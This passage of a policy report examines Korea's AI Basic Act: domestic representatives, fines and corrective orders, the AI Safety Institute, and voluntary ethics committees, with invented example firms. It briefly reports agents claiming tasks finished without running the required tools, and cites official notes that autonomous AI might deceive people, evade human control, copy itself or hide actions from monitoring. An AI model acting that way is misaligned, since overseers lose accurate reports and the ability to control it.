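Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026) describes the representative's role more broadly, as the local contact for government inquiries, data requests and compliance issues. The ministry may well use representatives that way, but 이's list doesn't mention labelling, user complaints or safety incidents. A 24-hour incident report under the draft Safety Notice might count as part of the Article 32 results. A foreign developer should decide in advance who would file it, because a report that must go through a law firm in Seoul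 could be delayed half a day by the time difference.

Some representatives may have almost nothing to do. Suppose a foreign firm's chatbot has two million Korean users a day, but its model is below the compute threshold and nobody uses it in a sensitive field. The firm would still need a representative, who would have no Article 32 results to submit and no Article 34 measures to support.

The representative can be a person or a company with an address or office in Korea. According to 이, the Act's official help desk doesn't require Korean nationality but expects the representative to communicate well in Korean. The operator must give the ministry the representative's name, address, phone number and email address, and publish them online. 이 sees the representative partly as a way for users to reach foreign technology companies, though answering users isn't one of the representative's three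 tasks.

If the representative breaks the Act while doing these tasks, Article 36(3) treats the violation as the operator's own. A law firm that files late therefore puts its client in breach. BSA wanted the rules to state that the representative is only a contact point and isn't legally liable for the operator's conduct. Since the operator already answers for the representative's violations, such a statement would mainly reassure prospective representatives.

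An operator that fails to appoint anyone can receive a fine without first receiving an order to comply, according to Chambers.

### A foreign developer with a Korean subsidiary, and one without

Tern, a hypothetical Canadian developer, sells software that scores job applicants. It has no office in Korea and earned 14 billion won from AI last year, so it appoints a law firm in Seoul as its domestic representative. The law firm asks the ministry whether the software is high-impact, and the ministry says it is.

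The lawyers then check Tern's Article 34 documents. They notice that the risk plan describes last year's version of the software, and they ask Tern's Toronto office for an updated plan. They can spot an old date or a missing page, but they can't tell whether the bias test was any good unless Tern shows them the data and they hire someone who understands it.

Plover, an invented American developer, has a subsidiary in Seoul whose 40 employees sell subscriptions, while engineers in Seattle run the service. Plover would still need a domestic representative under the interpretation a ministry official gave in an August article by the ZDNet Korea reporter 이나연 (2026), *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동*. The official said that the requirement depends on who actually operates the service, so having a Korean subsidiary doesn't exempt a foreign headquarters that runs it. This interpretation fits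 the wording of Article 36 reasonably well, because a subsidiary is a separate company and its office isn't necessarily the parent's.

Plover appoints the subsidiary. Its new model meets the three conditions for Article 32, and the risk team in Seattle writes the submission. The compliance manager in Seoul reads that the team has fixed a weakness that leaked users' files, and she asks to see the results of the repeat test. The Seattle office tells her they are confidential.

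None of the three tasks entitles her to see them. The task of checking documents concerns high-impact AI, so it doesn't clearly cover an Article 32 submission. She could refuse to send the submission, but Plover could replace her or appoint a law firm. Her refusal might make the filing late, but it wouldn't stop the launch, because the ministry doesn't have to approve the model first. If she sends the document and it is false, Plover will bear the consequences.

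### Who has appointed a representative

As of 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, Anthropic was the only foreign operator that had both appointed a representative and notified the ministry, according to ZDNet Korea. Google had filed and was adding material to its application. OpenAI had not completed the process. The ministry planned to meet the main foreign operators before the end of the year to hear why they were late and urge them to file. It is unconfirmed whether any others have finished since.

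Anthropic chose its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, and named a legal executive at its headquarters as the representative, Digital Today reports. The executive presumably acts for the subsidiary in this role. Anthropic had opened its Seoul office in June and planned a team there for commercial, technical, policy and operational work, ZDNet Korea reported. An executive at headquarters can probably reach the safety staff more easily than an outside law firm could. But the role doesn't give the executive a say over releases, and Digital Today doesn't report that Anthropic added that authority.

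People in the industry told ZDNet Korea that other large developers had delayed because they were already talking to the government about the Act and didn't consider a formal appointment urgent. Some firms may also be waiting to see whether the rules change. In May, Jo In-cheol of the Democratic Party and other legislators proposed a bill that would give a firm's Korean subsidiary priority as its representative. The bill would also require firms to name a responsible person, keep a permanent line of contact and notify the ministry when the representative changes.

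A ministry official told Digital Today that firms were still working out details such as the representative's authority because they worried less about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts or their position under international law. If the official is right, some firms think appointing a representative could commit them to more than receiving correspondence.

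The role may also change. The National Information Society Agency, a government body, published guidance on representatives on the day the Act took effect, according to DLA Piper. By August it had commissioned a study to define more precisely who must appoint a representative, what the role involves and how the procedure works. The study is also meant to suggest changes to the Decree and notices.

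The main trade complaint about the Act concerns the compute threshold, not the domestic representative. CCIA, an American technology trade group, argued in comments on the draft Decree that the threshold could apply mostly to American developers while sparing Korean and Chinese competitors. It said this could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States, though it conceded that the safety requirements were "not onerous". The government has a good answer to any complaint that Article 36 discriminates by applying only to foreign firms, because the ministry can already reach a Korean firm at its own office.

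### What happened under the privacy law

Korea used domestic representatives in its telecommunications and privacy laws before the AI Basic Act. Under the privacy law, as under the AI Basic Act, a company is responsible if the representative it appointed breaks the law while doing its tasks, according to the text in Prighter's *Designation of Domestic Agents*.

Under that law, many foreign firms chose a representative outside their own business. Before stricter rules took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator checked foreign firms that had Korean subsidiaries. Airbnb, Temu and Oracle were among those that had appointed their subsidiary, ZDNet Korea reports. Sixteen others, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had appointed a law firm or a separate company. The regulator advised those 16 to switch to their subsidiaries, and the amended law now requires a foreign firm with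 a Korean subsidiary to appoint that subsidiary.

The AI Basic Act has no such requirement yet, so foreign AI firms can make the same choice. A subsidiary could usually find out what headquarters is doing more easily than a law firm could, but a sales office may know little more than a law firm about the safety tests.

A recent data breach suggests that even having a subsidiary doesn't ensure fast reporting. Anthropic learned of an intrusion affecting its Claude Enterprise service on 10 October 2026 and reported a leak to the privacy regulator on 31 October, according to 서 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] 앤트로픽, 정보 유출 인지 21일 뒤 신고…'72시간 의무' 위반 논란*. The law requires firms to report a leak within 72 hours of learning of it. The breach exposed information from about 100 Korean business accounts, and Anthropic told its customers on 7 November. The regulator opened an investigation three days later. Anthropic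 didn't answer the reporters' questions.

Anthropic may have needed time to discover that the intruder had taken personal data, so the 72 hours may have started after 10 October. 서 and 최 don't discuss what its Korean representative knew or did. Although Anthropic had gone further than any other foreign developer in appointing a representative under the AI Basic Act, the Korean regulator waited three weeks for the report. A representative can't pass on a warning until someone at headquarters provides it.

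### Does the representative have any power over safety?

The three tasks give the representative no power to approve, delay or stop a release, no right to question safety staff, and no direct access to the board. The duty to check Article 34 documents gives a representative a good reason to ask for evidence, but 이's account of the Act mentions no duty on headquarters to provide it. 이 argues that the checking makes the representative more than a mailbox. That's true of a representative who takes the job seriously and has a cooperative client, but a firm can also appoint one who only forwards whatever arrives.

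Appointing a representative can still help a foreign developer's safety team a little. Someone outside the product team has to send a document to a regulator, and the firm is liable if that person breaks the Act in doing so. Before Plover's next submission, its head of safety could cite this to insist that the list of unresolved risks be complete. The argument would be stronger if a written rule gave the representative the full test results and required the head of safety to sign the submission, but Plover would have to make that rule itself.

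The Article 36 duty to appoint a domestic representative doesn't apply to Korean firms, which deal with the ministry themselves, so it has no direct effect on their safety bodies. A safety officer at Norae or Haneul gains no new post, information or veto from it.

A domestic representative might occasionally help a Korean firm that uses a foreign model. If Dari, the recruitment company, replaced Haneul's model with one from abroad, its risk team could write to the published representative and ask for the developer's test results. But the representative works for the developer and has no duty to answer customers, so Dari would still need a contractual right to see them.

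## How is the Act enforced, and how settled are its duties?

If a developer fails to assess the risks of a model covered by Article 32, the ministry must establish the breach and order the developer to correct it before it can impose a fine. It can then fine the developer only if the developer disobeys the order. A few simpler breaches, such as failing to appoint a domestic representative, carry a fine straight away.

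### From suspicion to fine

Article 40 lets the ministry open a fact-finding investigation when it knows of or suspects a breach of the transparency duty, the safety duty or the duties for high-impact AI. A report or complaint is also enough, according to Shin & Kim. A rejected job applicant or a rival company could trigger an investigation this way. The minister can inspect the firm and, where necessary, order it to suspend or correct its conduct, according to DLA Piper.

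Suppose the clinic whose records Norae's assistant copied complains to the ministry. Officials ask for Norae's risk assessments and find that nobody repeated the tests after engineers installed a filter. The advice to repeat them comes from a non-binding guideline, so the ministry would have to argue that Norae had failed to assess and reduce risk as the Act itself requires. If the ministry found a violation, it could order Norae to run the tests by 1 March. If Norae complied, it would owe no fine for the violation, even if the missing tests had contributed to the break-in. If it ignored the order, it could face a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000).

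Bae, Kim & Lee list three grounds for a fine under Article 43: failing to give the advance notice that the transparency duty requires, failing to appoint a domestic representative, and disobeying a corrective order. Choi, in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, also counts three. Breaching any other duty can lead to a fine only if the company then disobeys a corrective order.

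| Breach | Can the ministry fine the firm at once? |
|---|---|
| Not telling users in advance that a product runs on generative or high-impact AI (Article 31) | Yes |
| Not appointing a domestic representative (Article 36) | Yes |
| Not labelling what generative AI produces (Article 31) | No, only if the firm ignores an order |
| Not managing the risks of high-performance AI (Article 32) | No, only if the firm ignores an order |
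| Not meeting the duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | No, only if the firm ignores an order |
| Not assessing effects on basic rights (Article 35) | Apparently not, since firms only have to make an effort |

Some English accounts blur these distinctions. Semafor reports that someone who fails to label AI content could face a fine, but omits the order that must be issued first. The law firm Cooley includes refusing a government inspection among the conduct that can lead to a fine, but neither Bae, Kim & Lee's list nor Choi's count of three allows for it as a separate ground. If they are right, the ministry would need another way to deal with a firm that refused an inspection. Lee counts four grounds, but one is a leak of sensitive information by members of the national AI commission, which is unrelated to how a company manages its AI.

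The order could matter more than the fine, especially if it required a firm to stop offering a product. It's unclear how far such an order could go. The ministry might argue that Norae was breaking the law by offering the assistant without managing its risks, so Norae must take it offline. Norae would reply that the breach was a missing test and that running the test would correct it. If the ministry's view prevailed, the ministry could halt a product already on sale, though Norae could disobey and pay a fine of 30 million won. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry could fine a firm repeatedly for ignoring the same order.

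### How much is 30 million won to a developer?

Naver, one of Korea's largest AI developers, reported revenue of about 10.7 trillion won for 2024. That is roughly 20 million won a minute, so the maximum fine equals about a minute and a half of revenue:

30 million ÷ 10.7 trillion ≈ 0.0003 per cent

Choi compares the Korean maximum with EU fines of up to 7 per cent of turnover, and Lee compares it with the EU's maximum of 35 million euros. Both EU figures apply to uses of AI that the EU bans, so these comparisons exaggerate the difference. The EU's maximum for most other breaches, including those by developers of general-purpose models, is 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company of Naver's size, 3 per cent would be about 320 billion won, which is still more than 10,000 times the Korean maximum.

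The fine would matter more to a start-up, because one with annual revenue of 300 million won could lose a tenth of that revenue. The Act therefore threatens small firms more than the large firms whose models are more likely to reach the Article 32 threshold.

A safety officer trying to persuade colleagues at a large developer would do better to point out that an investigation could expose a badly run risk programme to the ministry, or that the firm might have to withdraw a product at short notice. Mentioning the fine won't persuade many of them.

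### The grace period

The idea of delaying the fines predates the Decree. At a confirmation hearing in July 2025, science minister nominee Bae Kyung-hoon, a former head of LG's AI research institute, supported amending the Act to suspend the fines, according to Yoo (2025), in *South Korea science minister nominee backs delaying AI law's fine provision*. In September the ministry promised a grace period of unspecified length. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from November 2025, set a minimum of one year.

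Shin & Kim describe the pause as covering fact-finding investigations and corrective orders as well as fines. But the day before the Act took effect, the ministry said it would still investigate, though only in exceptional cases involving deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*.

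The ministry could read that exception broadly and treat the clinic break-in as a human rights violation because medical records were stolen, or it could limit the exception to much graver abuses. So Norae can't safely assume that the grace period would protect it from an investigation.

The duties have applied since 22 January 2026. Mondaq's *A closer look at Korea's foundational AI Act*, written while the length of the pause in penalties was still under discussion, points out that firms must comply even during the pause. Safety teams inside AI developers are therefore already working under the law, although a fine is unlikely for now.

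Fines could begin as early as 22 January 2027, since the ministry promised a pause of "at least" a year. In July 2026, Lee asked whether the government would extend the pause beyond January, and recommended moving to phased enforcement with higher penalties instead. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has chosen a date. A firm would be wise to have its user notices and, if it needs one, its domestic representative in place by 22 January, because it could be fined for breaching those duties without a warning. A firm that neglected its risk management would still get an order before any fine.

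It is also unconfirmed whether the ministry has opened any investigation or issued any order under Article 40. The ministry plans to meet the foreign developers that were late in appointing a domestic representative, which suggests it prefers persuasion.

### What the AI Safety Institute can and can't do

The ministry also gets technical help from the AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research centre. Article 12 of the Act now gives the institute a legal basis (Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2026).

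The institute tested 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026, 이나연 reported in June. It published the models' names and the subjects of the tests but almost none of the results. One exception was Kanana, a model from the Korean internet company Kakao. People in the industry suspected that the institute was reluctant to reveal how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones.

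In June the institute published its first detailed report, on a joint test with Singapore of whether AI agents leak data. Agents that were good at their tasks often still handled sensitive information badly, and some reported a job as finished when they had not run the tools it required. The report labels the models A, B and C, so customers can't use it to decide which to avoid. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would publish as much as possible in future unless the company refused, so a developer can keep an embarrassing result from the public.

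The institute also can't compel a developer to hand over a model. In a November interview with ZDNet Korea, Kim said that companies don't invite the institute in just because it wants to test something, and called for access through diplomacy and new rules. In 2026 the institute signed an agreement with OpenAI, and the ministry signed others with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Anthropic agreement includes plans for adversarial testing of autonomous agents. The agreements evidently don't guarantee access, since Kim still called it an unsolved problem five months after the latest one.

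The ministry's power to inspect under Article 40 doesn't fill this gap, because it depends on a suspected breach or a complaint. The institute wants to test models before release, when there may be neither. It's also unclear whether an inspection would let officials run the model themselves or only read the firm's records.

Kim said the institute supplies evidence but doesn't approve or stop releases. The company or the government decides whether to launch a product or restrict a dangerous feature. Its evidence can still help an internal safety team. If Norae's assessors invited the institute to test the assistant, the head of product would find it harder to dismiss a warning as the opinion of a few cautious colleagues. The institute also tests models in Korean, which can produce different safety results from tests in English. But the assessors would need permission to share the model, possibly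 from the head of product.

The institute wants to build a sealed test facility that Korean firms could share, where a misbehaving agent couldn't reach outside systems. It plans to open a website for the public to report harm as early as the beginning of 2027. Kim wants procedures for obtaining AI agents' logs after an accident, including one abroad that affects Korean users. Without those logs, investigators may be unable to tell whether the user gave a bad instruction or the AI made a bad decision.

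### Is the law too weak or too burdensome?

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, privacy lawyer Min calls the framework "largely an empty shell". Writing about the September 2025 draft of the Decree, Min points to the delayed fines, the low maximum fine and the high compute threshold. The ministry could also have added new fields to the list of high-impact AI but chose not to. Min instead expects meaningful oversight to come from the privacy law, which has a stronger regulator.

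Min's criticism of the penalties is hard to answer, but other parts of Min's argument go too far. Min says the grace period lasts several years, but the ministry had not yet chosen a length and later announced that it would be at least one year. Min also argues that companies using another firm's AI escape most of their responsibilities if the developer has met its own, but Dari, for example, would still need its own human oversight and records.

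The privacy regulator's investigation of Anthropic in November supports Min's prediction about where enforcement will come from. But privacy law deals with personal data, so it would do little about a model that helps someone write malware or an agent that damages a water plant.

*Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope* (Lee, 2025) reports that civil society groups go further and regard the rules as close to no regulation at all. According to the Stimson paper, they also object that the rules require paperwork without ensuring that the AI is safe. The paper gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from the American company xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. The Act would require a label on such a picture but wouldn't protect the person in it, though Korea punishes the making of sexual deepfakes under a separate law. Korea's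 human rights commission also warned that the Decree's lack of clarity would probably create loopholes.

Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service also argued at the November seminar that the Act does too little to address compensation for victims and the division of responsibility between a developer and the company running its AI, 김 reports. Jeong wants the government to work out how existing damages law and insurance would apply. If courts could make firms pay for the harm their AI causes, a safety team could make a much stronger financial case than it can with a 30-million-won fine.

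Industry groups see the same law as a burden. In its October 2025 comments, BSA reported fears that the duties would discourage innovation and investment. According to the Stimson paper, a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance found that 98 per cent of 101 Korean AI start-ups didn't feel ready to comply. The Act applies to firms of every size, including small start-ups that may have no lawyer. One legislator proposed delaying the Act until January 2029.

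Start-ups also feared Article 40. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* described industry concern in April 2025 that reports about unlabelled AI content could lead to investigations, and that just one investigation could cripple a small company. The government considered softening the clause through the Decree and later promised to investigate only in exceptional cases. That promise should have removed most of the immediate danger, but the fear may return when the grace period ends.

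The ministry has replied to industry that it is keeping regulation to a minimum, delaying fines and running a help desk for firms. Supporters of a lenient start can similarly tell civil society that fining firms under definitions nobody yet understands would be unfair and might encourage them to hide problems. That justifies delaying fines, but not capping them at an amount large developers would barely notice once the delay ends.

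The two complaints are compatible, because a firm can spend a lot on lawyers to find out what a vague duty means even if the penalty for ignoring it is tiny. Careful companies then bear most of the cost, since careless ones can skip the legal advice and wait for an order. Choi Kyoungjin, the law professor who counted the three grounds for fines, argues that unclear regulation is worse than strict regulation, according to Financial News' *Ten Days Before the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Choi's main example is the Act's definition of high-impact AI, which mixes up AI that greatly affects people with AI that is dangerous. For instance, a credit-scoring system that works perfectly well can still decide whether someone gets a mortgage.

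The confusion extends to AI used only inside a company. The newspaper Busan Ilbo reported that the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, proposed 19 changes to the Act in October 2026 and complained that in-house AI faces the same rules as AI for customers. Kang Ji-won had the opposite worry, that lenders would read the Act as not covering in-house AI at all.

Clearer definitions and higher fines would address much of both complaints, because firms would know what the Act requires and large firms would have a reason to comply.

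### What may still change

The ministry launched its study group in March 2026 because some of the comments it received on the Act needed further consultation or changes to the law. The group includes academics, industry associations and civil society organisations. BSA says in its August comments that it is a member. BSA wants the Safety Notice delayed until the resulting amendments to the Act are final, followed by another consultation.

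Waiting for a review makes sense if it may change who has to comply. But BSA wants the ministry to wait for a review that BSA would help conduct, and the wait could be long. After the study group finishes its draft articles, the National Assembly would have to pass a bill and the ministry might have to amend the Decree. The last amendments took almost seven months from passage to take full effect. On a similar timetable, the ministry would probably not issue the notice until well into 2027, and until then developers would have only the non-binding guideline for the details of Article 32. The ministry could instead adopt the least disputed parts of the notice now, such as a short first report of a serious incident, and leave scope to the study group.

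Legislators have their own plans. Of the nine amendment bills they filed over the summer, seven had gone to the Assembly's science committee by 7 August and two were open for public comment, according to 안. They pull in different directions:

- Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party wants to class AI that greatly affects job placement, the allocation of work and personnel management as high-impact. This would extend the Article 34 duties to many systems that employers use on their existing staff.
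- A bill from Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party would remove the labelling duty where AI only helps with simple editing, such as correcting colours.
- Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party would have developers add marks that machines can read, and make the companies using their models add labels that people can see.
- Chae Hyun-il, also of the Democratic Party, would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI and to control which systems it can enter.

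None of the nine, as 안 describes them, would raise the maximum fine.

On 6 November, the national AI strategy council adopted a framework under which ministries should amend the Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover, will get separate legislation. The preference for amendments makes it more likely that a company's safety team will face new duties as changes to rules it already follows.

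Ten days later, the government promised to supplement the Act to support business innovation, according to a ZDNet Korea headline. That sounds more like relief for firms than stricter enforcement, but a headline is weak evidence of what the amendments will contain. At the seminar the same day, Jeong urged the government to study the social and economic effects of any new rule before writing it into law.

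The ministry is also preparing a national master plan for AI safety, due by the end of December 2026. According to *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표* (김, 2026), a working group of about 25 people began advising on the plan in October. Its members come from government, the AI Safety Institute, Korean and foreign AI companies, start-ups and research bodies. The draft has three aims: a national system for managing AI safety, a stronger response to the risks of the most advanced AI, and safer AI in everyday life.

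It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has completed the plan. Such a plan wouldn't normally bind companies by itself, but it could guide later amendments. If the ministry wants to strengthen its response to advanced AI, the plan would be an obvious place to propose giving the institute a right to test models before release.

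## Does the Act require a safety committee or give one power over releases?

The Act doesn't require any firm to have a safety committee, and it doesn't give any internal body the power to stop a release. Article 28 comes closest. It lets firms set up their own ethics committees but doesn't require them to. DLA Piper calls the article a legal basis for such committees, and CSET writes that the law "encourages" them.

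Under Article 28, each organisation decides whether to create an ethics committee, and the article's title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation uses the plural "committees". Some English summaries give a different impression. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Bill on Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust-Based Foundations* lists a "Civilian Voluntary AI Ethics Committee" among the bodies the law establishes, as if it were a single national institution like the AI Safety Institute.

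### The committee a firm may set up

Article 28, as the National Assembly passed it in December 2024, covers AI operators, universities and research institutes that work on AI, and any other AI-related organisations that the Decree adds. Each of them "may have" ("둘 수 있다") a committee to help it follow the national AI ethics principles. The article gives the committee these tasks:

- check whether the organisation follows the principles when it researches, develops and uses AI
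- study safety problems and possible violations of human rights
- investigate and supervise how the organisation carries out its AI work, and the results
- train researchers and other staff in the principles
- write ethics guidelines for particular fields.

Supervision is the most promising of these tasks for anyone worried about a release. A committee at Norae, the invented developer of an AI assistant, could cite it when asking why nobody had repeated the test for leaked files. But the article doesn't require anyone at Norae to answer. If the committee concluded that the assistant was unsafe, it could put that in writing and add it to the staff training, but the article wouldn't require Norae to act on that conclusion.

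The organisation decides how the committee is made up and run, within a few limits. The committee must include both men and women, at least one person with the knowledge and experience to judge whether the AI is socially and ethically acceptable, and at least one person from outside the organisation. Norae could therefore give five of seven seats to product managers, choose an outsider who rarely objects, and replace that person if they started to object. The article doesn't specify who chairs the committee, how often it meets or who reads its findings.

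The minister may, but need not, issue a standard guideline to help committees stay fair and neutral. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has done so. A good guideline could recommend a majority of outside members, fixed terms and direct access to the board, but it would only be advisory, and firms don't have to create a committee.

The membership limits bind a firm that sets up an Article 28 committee, but breaking them appears to carry no penalty. The provisions on ministry investigations and fines don't mention ethics committees. A firm could probably also avoid the limits by calling its committee something else.

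China has considered making such committees compulsory. A draft regulation, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required technology companies, universities and other organisations that create AI to set up an ethics review committee or outsource the review. The government released a final trial version in April 2026. According to CSET, the committees in the draft had to confirm that the technology didn't endanger human lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". A legal requirement ensures that a committee exists, but the state can then give it a purpose unrelated to safety, a danger that Korea's voluntary model at least avoids.

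### The principles the committee would apply

The government adopted the principles on 21 August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect, in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026). They replaced 2020 guidelines that the ministry wanted to update for generative AI, AI agents and robots, according to Money Today (2026). The document sets out three values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven principles: human-centredness, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, accountability, safety, reliability and transparency. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) emphasises that the principles apply to people who use AI as well as to firms that develop and provide it.

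A committee could use the accountability principle, under which suppliers of AI should make clear who has which role, responsibility and decision-making authority, and should record their main decisions. Norae's committee could ask who has the authority to postpone the July launch. If nobody knows, the firm still needs to make that authority clear. But Norae could satisfy the principle just as well by writing down that the head of product decides alone.

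Under the safety principle, suppliers should check from the development stage whether people could misuse their AI to cause large-scale harm. The explanatory notes add that more autonomous AI might deliberately deceive people, evade human control or copy itself. On this basis, a committee could investigate a model that hides its actions from monitoring software, even if the model has harmed nobody. The draft Safety Notice might not require a report in that case, so the voluntary principles may cover more here than the proposed binding rule.

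The reliability principle is also practical, since it calls for a minimum performance standard suited to the AI's purpose. A committee could cite it to insist that Norae set its limit on leaked files before seeing the test results. The wording is unusually firm ("해야 한다", or "must"), but the document states that it has no legal force, and its notes warn against treating the explanations as new duties.

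The principles also aren't ranked. When two conflict, the people involved should discuss the circumstances and find a balance. Suppose Norae plans a free medical assistant for villages without a doctor, but it sometimes gives the wrong drug dose. The head of product can cite inclusiveness as a reason to launch now, and the committee can cite safety as a reason to wait. Both would be applying the principles correctly, so the person with authority over the launch would decide.

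Critics made a similar point as soon as the government announced the document. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (Lee, 2026) quotes law professor Choi Kyoungjin as saying that "there are no sanctions for not following them". Choi, who considers unclear rules worse than strict ones, wants industries and companies to write more concrete codes for particular services. An industry official told Lee that the principles have little practical effect because developers obviously have to do these things anyway.

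A committee can use the official's remark to ask for evidence, since a firm that already does all this should have no trouble producing the test results and the record of who decided what. Choi's criticism is harder to answer. The fairness requirement, for instance, means that the committee at Haneul, the invented developer of a hiring model, must consider whether the model scores women lower than men, but it doesn't specify how large a gap is too large. Lee reports that the government plans to publish case studies and self-assessment checklists for different sectors, which might supply some figures. Until then, each committee has to choose its own figures and defend them to colleagues who would prefer different ones.

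### How three bodies do on the five tests

Between them, the Act and the ministry's guidance describe three bodies: an Article 28 committee, the independent assessors of high-performance AI, and the people who oversee high-impact AI. The table applies the five tests of formal authority to each. In it, "must" marks a binding rule, and "should" marks guidance that a firm may depart from. The entries on assessors follow Eichen's account of the Safety Guideline.

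| Test | Article 28 committee | Independent assessors of high-performance AI | Overseers of high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule require it to exist? | No. A firm may set one up (Act) | Should exist (Safety Guideline) | Must exist, and the firm must publish a name (Act and Decree) |
| Is it independent? | Must have at least one outside member, if it exists (Act) | Should be independent of development, business and marketing (Safety Guideline) | Risk staff should be separate from planning and development (operator guideline). No rule for the named overseer |
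| Does it have a right to information? | Its tasks include investigation, but no rule obliges anyone to cooperate | No stated right | Should have the tools to watch the running system (operator guideline). No stated right to development records |
| Can it approve, delay or stop a release? | No | No. A high rating should send the plan for reducing the risk to someone more senior (Safety Guideline) | Should be able to pause or disable a running system (operator guideline). No say over its launch |
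| Does it report to the chief executive or board? | The firm decides | Not stated | Not stated |

The assessors have the strongest formal independence, but it comes from a guideline, and the Article 32 duty behind it probably covers no Korean developer yet. The overseers have the firmest legal basis, in the Act and the Decree. Even so, some firms may not have to create anything new, because Article 34(3) treats a firm that has taken equivalent measures under certain other laws as having met these duties.

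Overseers can switch off a running system, but the operator guideline ties that power to something going wrong. An overseer who simply thinks a launch came too early has no criterion to cite for undoing it, so the power does not make up for the missing veto over releases.

The firm can make the power more useful by writing criteria for when to use it. Suppose Dari, the recruitment company that uses Haneul's model, decides in advance that the service must stop if one group's pass rate falls below 80 per cent of another's. On the first day, 300 men and 200 women apply. The service passes 75 of the men (25 per cent) and 30 of the women (15 per cent), so the women's rate is 60 per cent of the men's. The overseer can switch the service off that evening without asking anyone. But the 500 applicants have already received their scores, and a test before the launch would have caught the problem before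 it affected them.

The ministry evidently knew of arrangements that deal with release more directly. The operator guideline draws on a risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, and one of the items it cites is a decision on whether development or deployment should go ahead. The ministry's notice on Article 34 lists what a risk management plan must contain, including a risk policy and an organisation to manage risk, but omits that decision. For firms that build their own models, the guideline calls a separate verification team "ideal" ("이상적"), which gives a safety officer little support in discussions about a launch.

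Changing this might not need a new Act. Besides the five duties, Article 34 has a sixth item covering any further safety and reliability measures that the national AI strategy council decides on for high-impact AI. The council could perhaps use it to ask for a risk officer's written approval before release, although the Decree would have to set out how firms should comply. It is unconfirmed whether the council has used this item.

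### Rules that say more about power inside a firm

#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, like Korea's guidelines, but developers have more reason to follow it. According to Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026), the Code is a practical benchmark for showing compliance with the EU's AI Act, and developers that don't use it may have a harder time proving compliance. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a systemic risk.

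The version published in July 2025 includes a commitment on who is responsible for that risk. A developer can meet it by dividing the work among four roles. The executives who run research and product development own the risks that their work creates. At least one executive who isn't in charge of research or products, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors how they manage those risks. A committee of the board, or another suitably independent body, oversees the whole process, and someone such as the head of internal audit checks that it works. The developer also commits to giving these people enough staff, money, computing power and access to information.

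Any developer that signed the chapter and kept to it would therefore satisfy four of the five tests. The fifth is the power to stop a release. The Code commits the developer to go ahead with a model only after determining that its systemic risks are acceptable, but it doesn't give the risk executive a veto. Korea's guidance doesn't make going ahead depend on whether the risks are acceptable. If Norae's leaks counted as a systemic risk under the Code, Norae would have to decide before 15 July whether it could accept them.

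Some Korean developers could face these expectations in the EU before they face any under Article 32, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's compute threshold but well below Korea's. Korea AISI published its guide to the Code partly for Korean companies that sell in Europe and partly to help align the AI Basic Act with international rules. Borrowing the Code's division of responsibility would be sensible.

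#### California's SB 53

김 describes California's SB 53 as requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks and protecting employees who report risks. As signed in September 2025, the law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each framework must cover the internal governance that makes sure the company follows its own procedures. It must also explain how the company considers risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model.

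The law doesn't specify the form of that governance, so a developer could publish a framework in which the chief executive decides everything. But the developer has to comply with what it publishes, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. If the framework requires a safety committee to approve each frontier model, a launch without that approval breaks the law as well as company policy. The drawback is that a cautious lawyer will advise the company to leave that requirement out.

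The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether they go to the authorities or to someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share what it receives with officers and directors at least every quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a warning. But a warning could take up to three months to reach directors, by which time the model may have launched, and the channel gives nobody the power to delay a launch.

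No article title in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's list mentions whistleblowers. Korea has a general law that protects people who report breaches of the statutes it names, but it is unconfirmed whether the AI Basic Act is one of them. Norae's statistician, who thinks 1,000 clean test runs prove very little, should check whether it is before writing to the ministry.

#### Korea's privacy and security officers

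Korean law already has a stronger model. A company that handles personal data must appoint a chief privacy officer. Under Article 31 of the Personal Information Protection Act, the company must ensure that the officer can work independently and, unless it has good reason, can't penalise the officer for doing the job. The officer may look into how the company handles personal data at any time and ask the people involved for reports. An officer who learns of a violation must correct it at once and, if necessary, report this to the head of the organisation.

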